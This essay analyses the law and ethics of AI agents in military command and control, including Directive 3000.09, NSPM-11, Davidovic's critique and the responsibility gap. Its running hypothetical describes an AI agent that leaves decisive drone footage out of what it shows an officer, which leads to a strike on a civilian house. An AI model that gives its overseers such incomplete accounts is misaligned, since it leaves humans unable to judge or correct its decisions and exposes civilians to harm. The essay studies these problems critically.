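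A harder legal question, which the treaty rules don't settle, is what the major should have known. Many states judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available to her at the time. The film was in the division's database, and the major could have opened it in seconds had she known to look. If "available" means only what the screen showed, a headquarters could reduce its legal exposure by buying an agent that shows less. It seems better to require a staff to take feasible steps to find out what an agent left out. Agents may even raise the standard of care, because a staff has little excuse for not looking when software can find every recent image of a house in two seconds.

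### Directive 3000.09 and its boundary

The best-known US policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define this as human approval of each attack. It also doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out.

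The directive does have useful rules for a hand-off. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review, a rule that would be hard to apply to an agent with persistent memory.

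Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns.

The more immediate limitation for agentic C2 is the directive's scope. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the readiness agent or Army Cyber Command's agents. The agent in the farmhouse case is harder to classify. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but in this case a major intervened. Even if the agent and the guns together form one weapon system, as a lawyer might argue, it would probably count as semi-autonomous because a human approves each target, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review.

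CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes extending the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions. This would cover an agent that gives firing orders by itself, but not one that proposes targets for approval. Yet CSIS also says any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would come within the directive, which is a much wider test. Under that test, even an agent that routes ammunition trucks might need approval from three senior officials. A definition based on effects would need to specify how direct those effects must be.

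The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year, more often than the every two to three years Annett and Giordano had recommended. The 90 days ended on 3 September. Just Security, a law and policy site, described the update as still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. The site supported tighter definitions but not an overhaul, partly because people routinely confuse "agentic warfare" with autonomous weapons.

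Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers planning agents as well as weapons. It requires AI in national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This helps with a convoy that can turn back, but monitoring outcomes comes too late for a shell that has been fired. CSIS reads the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command. But the relevant sentence concerns obligations on matters such as free speech, privacy and limits on surveillance, and doesn't settle who answers for a mistaken strike.

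### Which policies bind anyone

Other US policy documents encourage wider use of agents. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing and trying out agents that help manage battles and support decisions (cited in Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*). The same month, the department's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

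*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the department also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new version foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The department responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about future systems, but the department's assurance covers only decisions that count as critical.

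NATO's principles for AI call for clear human responsibility. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI requires humans to remain accountable for a system's effects.

A group of government experts at the United Nations in Geneva has spent years negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The December 2025 version states that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is needed to keep the use of these weapons within international law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of them. A separate process, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military AI more broadly. Its Global Commission warned in 2025 that human judgement about the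 use of force might erode, and called for rules covering a system's whole life, from design onwards.

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it cover an agent that only proposes options? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States and individuals | Yes, through the people who use its options in an attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US department | Mostly not |
| NSPM-11 | US agencies, though outsiders can't enforce it in court | Yes |
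| US targeting doctrine | US commanders, as guidance | Yes, for targeting |
| British directive on dependable AI | The ministry's own projects | Yes |
| NATO principles | Nobody legally; allies have made a political commitment | Yes |
| UN text of December 2025 | Nobody, since it is a negotiating draft | Only as part of a lethal autonomous weapon |
| REAIM commission's report | Nobody | Yes |

The texts that deal most directly with human judgement are mostly about weapons, and the ones that cover planning agents are mostly general. Annett doubts that multinational norms will catch up soon, because states gain more from acting quickly than from agreeing on rules, which is slow.

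### Initiative and interpretation move to the agent

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that agents can make human judgement ineffective even when a human approves every strike. She focuses on agents in which a language model runs the whole process of combining intelligence. Older software stops for human input at points programmers fixed beforehand, whereas these agents decide whether to task another sensor, accept a lower level of confidence or call a human. Even if the instructions specify when to call a human, the model interprets them.

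The agent also interprets the evidence. Suppose a drone films four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted message contains a fuel request for a different number of trucks. The agent may treat the mismatch as an error or as a sign that more trucks are hidden nearby. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events change, and its memory affects how it interprets both her intent and the next report.

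According to Davidovic, this moves two kinds of authority from people to software. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority is the right and duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. She proposes a minimum test for an attack: human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification for what happened. The way intelligence was combined often explains why one building was hit and not another. She concludes that if an agent combines the intelligence, human judgement fails the test, and that some agents can't justifiably be part of the kill chain.

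One objection to Davidovic's argument is that developers and testers exercised judgement before the agent entered service. She replies that the agent's goals and memory change too much afterwards for those people's intentions to explain a particular strike. Another objection is that people can oversee the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks it takes too many steps for anyone to follow, so a second agent would have to oversee it. The human would then be judging whether the second agent was working properly, not whether a target was lawful.

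The remaining objection is that a human makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this to a case in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that somebody resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. She signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for her mistake.

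The comparison is persuasive about approval, but it is weaker evidence about agents than Davidovic suggests. Human staffs also select what a commander sees, although the commander can at least ask an officer why he left the alibi out. The argument is also mostly conceptual. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such agents, and that no public evidence shows a language model at the core of Lattice, the Anduril battle-management product she uses as an illustration. The UN text she relies on concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so applying it to software that prepares a human decision requires arguing from its purpose rather than its wording.

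### When approval counts as judgement

In the farmhouse case, the major's approval fails Davidovic's test because the best explanation for the strike is that the agent discarded the film. If the screen had listed "one drone film from 2300, excluded because of camera record", and the major had had ten minutes to open it but approved without looking, her decision would be a central part of the explanation. So approval can count as human judgement, depending on what the officer is able to find out.

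More careful review doesn't solve this by itself. The officer also needs at least one source that the agent didn't choose. In an invented example, an agent wrongly proposes 100 civilian buildings as targets over a campaign, and in 70 cases it leaves out the fact that would expose the mistake. An officer who reviewed the displayed evidence perfectly would have grounds to reject only 30. Sending a drone to look at every building just before the strike would prevent 80 of the 100 strikes if it revealed civilians 80% of the time, whatever the agent had displayed. However, the flights would take time and might warn the enemy.

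She also needs enough time to use that source and the freedom to refuse a strike without damaging her career. If any of these is missing, her signature is evidence only that she allowed the strike, not that she used her own judgment in doing so.

Annett proposes spreading human influence across the whole process. Besides humans in and on the loop, she describes a human "near the loop", who continuously influences how the system frames problems, what thresholds it uses and how it interprets intent. In the division, an officer could review every evening which sources the agent had started to discount. He would probably have noticed that it no longer relied on a camera after dark. This is much less work than checking every proposal, though he would miss anything the agent learned later that night.

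Davidovic considers it unrealistic to ban these agents from combining intelligence and managing battles. She instead wants better tests, software limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and a maximum distance between human judgement and the outcome. She also warns that insisting on a nominal human sign-off can distract from these measures. Her warning seems right, but armed forces should have the measures working before they give up the sign-off, which still catches some errors.

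### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could kill people without anyone being fairly responsible for it. Applied to agents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and prevented it.
2. An agent's decision can result from a combination of training, memory and events that nobody could have foreseen.
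3. Nobody can then be fairly blamed for the harm it causes.
4. It is wrong to wage war in a way that leaves nobody responsible for such deaths.

The usual reply disputes the second step. The official could foresee that an agent which discards sources would sometimes discard the wrong one, even if nobody could foresee the strike on this particular farmhouse. If tests suggest that 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, whoever authorises it to make 500 should expect about ten wrong ones, and can be blamed for accepting that number or for providing too few officers to catch them. This makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it, because an agent may fail in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

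The fourth step is also open to doubt, because war already includes deaths for which no individual deserves blame. For example, a careful commander can attack a house on good evidence that turns out to be false. The gap in responsibility seems most troubling when an armed force could easily have avoided it, for instance by testing the agent with a full memory, and chose not to.

In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the nearest human can likewise absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and the people who built it. The major is exposed to this because her name is on the approval, and punishing her is simpler than examining the memory design, the test programme and the workload. Punishing her would also leave the agent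 in service with the same fault, so the next major could make the same mistake.

### What owning the risk requires

Nichols replies that the commander owns every risk she delegates. This rule ensures that somebody answers for the decision, and it gives the commander a reason to be careful, since she can't blame the software. It is a sound way to decide who must explain the strike, investigate it and correct the cause, but whether she deserves punishment depends on what she knew and what she could do.

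To be held responsible for an agent's decisions, a commander would need to know roughly how often it is wrong in present conditions, which sources it uses, and how it has changed since it was tested. She would also need the power to restrict what it is permitted to do, add reviewers or stop using it. If her superiors ordered her to use the agent, cut her staff because of it and gave her no access to its memory, she has very little of that knowledge or power, and most of the responsibility should move up to the people who made those decisions.

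Responsibility can also move away from the supplier. NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system its forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. There are good military reasons for this, but a developer who discovers the memory fault after the system is fielded may be unable to correct it alone. The developer can still warn the department, and whoever has the power to approve the correction should then answer for any delay.

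Annett and Giordano want accountability to remain unambiguous from configuration to later review, along a chain that includes designers, commanders and operators. Responsibility would be clearer if each person signed for the part he or she controls, because people who are all responsible for everything can easily blame one another. The developer could sign for how memory affects the choice of sources, the official for the conditions the tests covered, the commander for the agent's permission and the number of reviewers, and the major for the checks she made before approving. An inquiry into the farmhouse strike could then compare what each person signed for with what happened.
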